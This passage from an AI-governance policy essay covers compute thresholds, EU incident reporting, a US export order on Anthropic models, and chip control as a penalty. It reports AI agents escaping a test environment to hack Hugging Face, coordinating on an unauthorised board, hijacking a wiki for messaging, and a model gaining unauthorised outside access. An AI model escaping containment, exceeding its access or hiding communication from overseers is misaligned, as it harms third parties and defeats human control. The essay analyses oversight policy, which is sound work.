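It would then be far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's, which it would fall below about three months later. The estimate is uncertain, and each halving could plausibly take five to 14 months. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today could therefore fall below the EU's threshold in anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, found faster progress, though its estimate was broadly consistent with earlier ones.

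The price of running AI models falls much faster than the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. The price also depends on cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers, so it would be a mistake to use it to estimate training computation. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the price falls about 40-fold a year. If training computation fell that fast, the same ability would take only about 6 × 10²² operations after two years.

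The largest training runs have also been growing, so a fixed threshold can keep covering the newest models while missing older abilities. Shavit suggests that this may be good enough, because society most needs time to adapt to new abilities. That reasoning is more convincing for unknown dangers than for known ones. In July 2026, Alexander expected models that anybody can download to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos within six to 12 months. If he is right, by mid-2027 people will not need to train a model to use the abilities that alarmed the US government.

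Lowering the threshold would keep older abilities covered but require more inspectors. If a limit of 10²⁵ fell eightfold in two years to keep up with better methods, Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors would rise to about 1,900, even if the world had no more chips than before. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, while California's legislature would have to pass one.

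### Whether a chip rule would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in

Agents escaped their test environment during one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

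No existing chip rule would have prevented or revealed this. OpenAI was allowed to use the chips, so a registry would have shown nothing unusual, and a customer check would only have confirmed OpenAI's identity. A cap on training could have stopped the attack only if it was low enough to stop OpenAI from making the models. A rule that required safety tests before release would not have helped much either, since the agents escaped during a test.

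More ambitious controls might have helped investigators afterwards. Shavit suggests that chips could also record the weights of running models, which would have confirmed which models were on the machines but not what they were doing. Heim wants data centres to have a "big red off switch" for cases where someone loses control of an AI system, and a government with such a switch could have ended the attack once officials knew about it. But OpenAI could already stop its own agents. The attack went on for days, which suggests that noticing it was harder than stopping it.

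A rule about how companies isolate their tests might have prevented the break-in. A government could make the rule a condition of a data centre's licence, for example by requiring dangerous evaluations to run on machines with no internet connection. Plan A's limit on outgoing data would probably not be enough, because a hacker's commands contain much less data than a stolen model. Hardware licensing would give the government a way to enforce the rule, but somebody would first have to understand how AI agents escape. The same rule could also be part of an ordinary safety law that didn't mention chips.

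### What the EU's reporting duty achieved

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of models above its threshold to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. According to Tech Policy Press, the office could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026, days after the break-in became public. The Next Web reported that the unit with these powers had 36 people, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

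Herbosch and Bastians (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. They conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. The Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so a company could argue that an unreleased model falls outside it.

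Reporting has been patchy in other cases. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI did file a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when that report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported the takeover "without undue delay".

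Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the AI Office has since found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The Office asked Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission was still gathering information late that month.

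The reporting duty did not prevent any of these incidents, but it gave a regulator grounds to question the companies within months, without any access to their chips. Its main weakness is that the company has to notice the incident and decide that it is serious. A chip registry would not provide an independent check on this, because an escaped agent may use no more computing power than a contained one.

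### The order against Claude Fable

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order came from BIS, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. People often call this a ban on Fable, which describes the effect accurately, but the order itself covered only foreign nationals.

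Anthropic and the US government disagree about whether the danger justified suspending access to Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details, but it believes the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It says the method revealed only minor software flaws that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem led to the controls. Each side has an interest in its own version. If Anthropic is right, the government cut off one model while others with the same ability stayed on sale.

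The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its leading models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

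The government got a leading model off the market almost at once and obtained early access to later ones without using controls on chips. This is good evidence that control over hardware isn't necessary for an American company that obeys the law. But the order was an odd safety measure because it relied on export law. It restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality. It also left Anthropic's American employees free to use both models inside the company, though internal use can be dangerous too. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

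Anthropic says it supports letting the government block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could also cover internal use and apply regardless of nationality. It would need competent testers, but it would let officials judge the model itself instead of guessing at its dangers from the size of the training run.

### Whether withholding chips makes other rules enforceable

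People who favour chip regulation can accept all of this and still want to use control over chips as a penalty. Officials could learn about a model from tests, reports and whistleblowers, and then use the chip supply to make its developer obey. Heim describes the offer the United States could make to other countries as "you only get these chips if you follow these rules". On this view, chip control serves to enforce the rules that reveal whether a model is safe, so it doesn't have to reveal this itself.

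Cutting off a developer's chips would be a stronger penalty than a fine. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales, which a rich company might accept to stay ahead. Losing its chips for a month would stop most of its sales and its research. Officials could also penalize a developer without an off-switch, by blocking sales of new chips to it. If the developer had to triple its computing power every year to keep up with its rivals, it would have a third of what it needed after one year and a ninth after two.

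Control of chips would matter most for developers that a government can't reach in other ways, such as foreign companies that ignore its courts but depend on its chips. It matters less for companies such as Anthropic, which obeyed a letter within hours. It would also do little against someone who had already copied a dangerous model, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

Cutting off a company's chips is such a severe penalty that a government would find it difficult to use. It would also hurt the company's customers, and Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. Officials might therefore hesitate to do it for anything short of a disaster, and companies would know that.

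Harsh penalties can also make companies hide their mistakes. The AI Office learned about the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI itself. If a company could lose its chips for reporting an incident, its managers would have a strong reason to decide that the incident wasn't serious enough to report. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A government with power over chips could go further by promising to take chips away only from companies that conceal an incident or defy a safety order, and not from those that report promptly and fix the problem.
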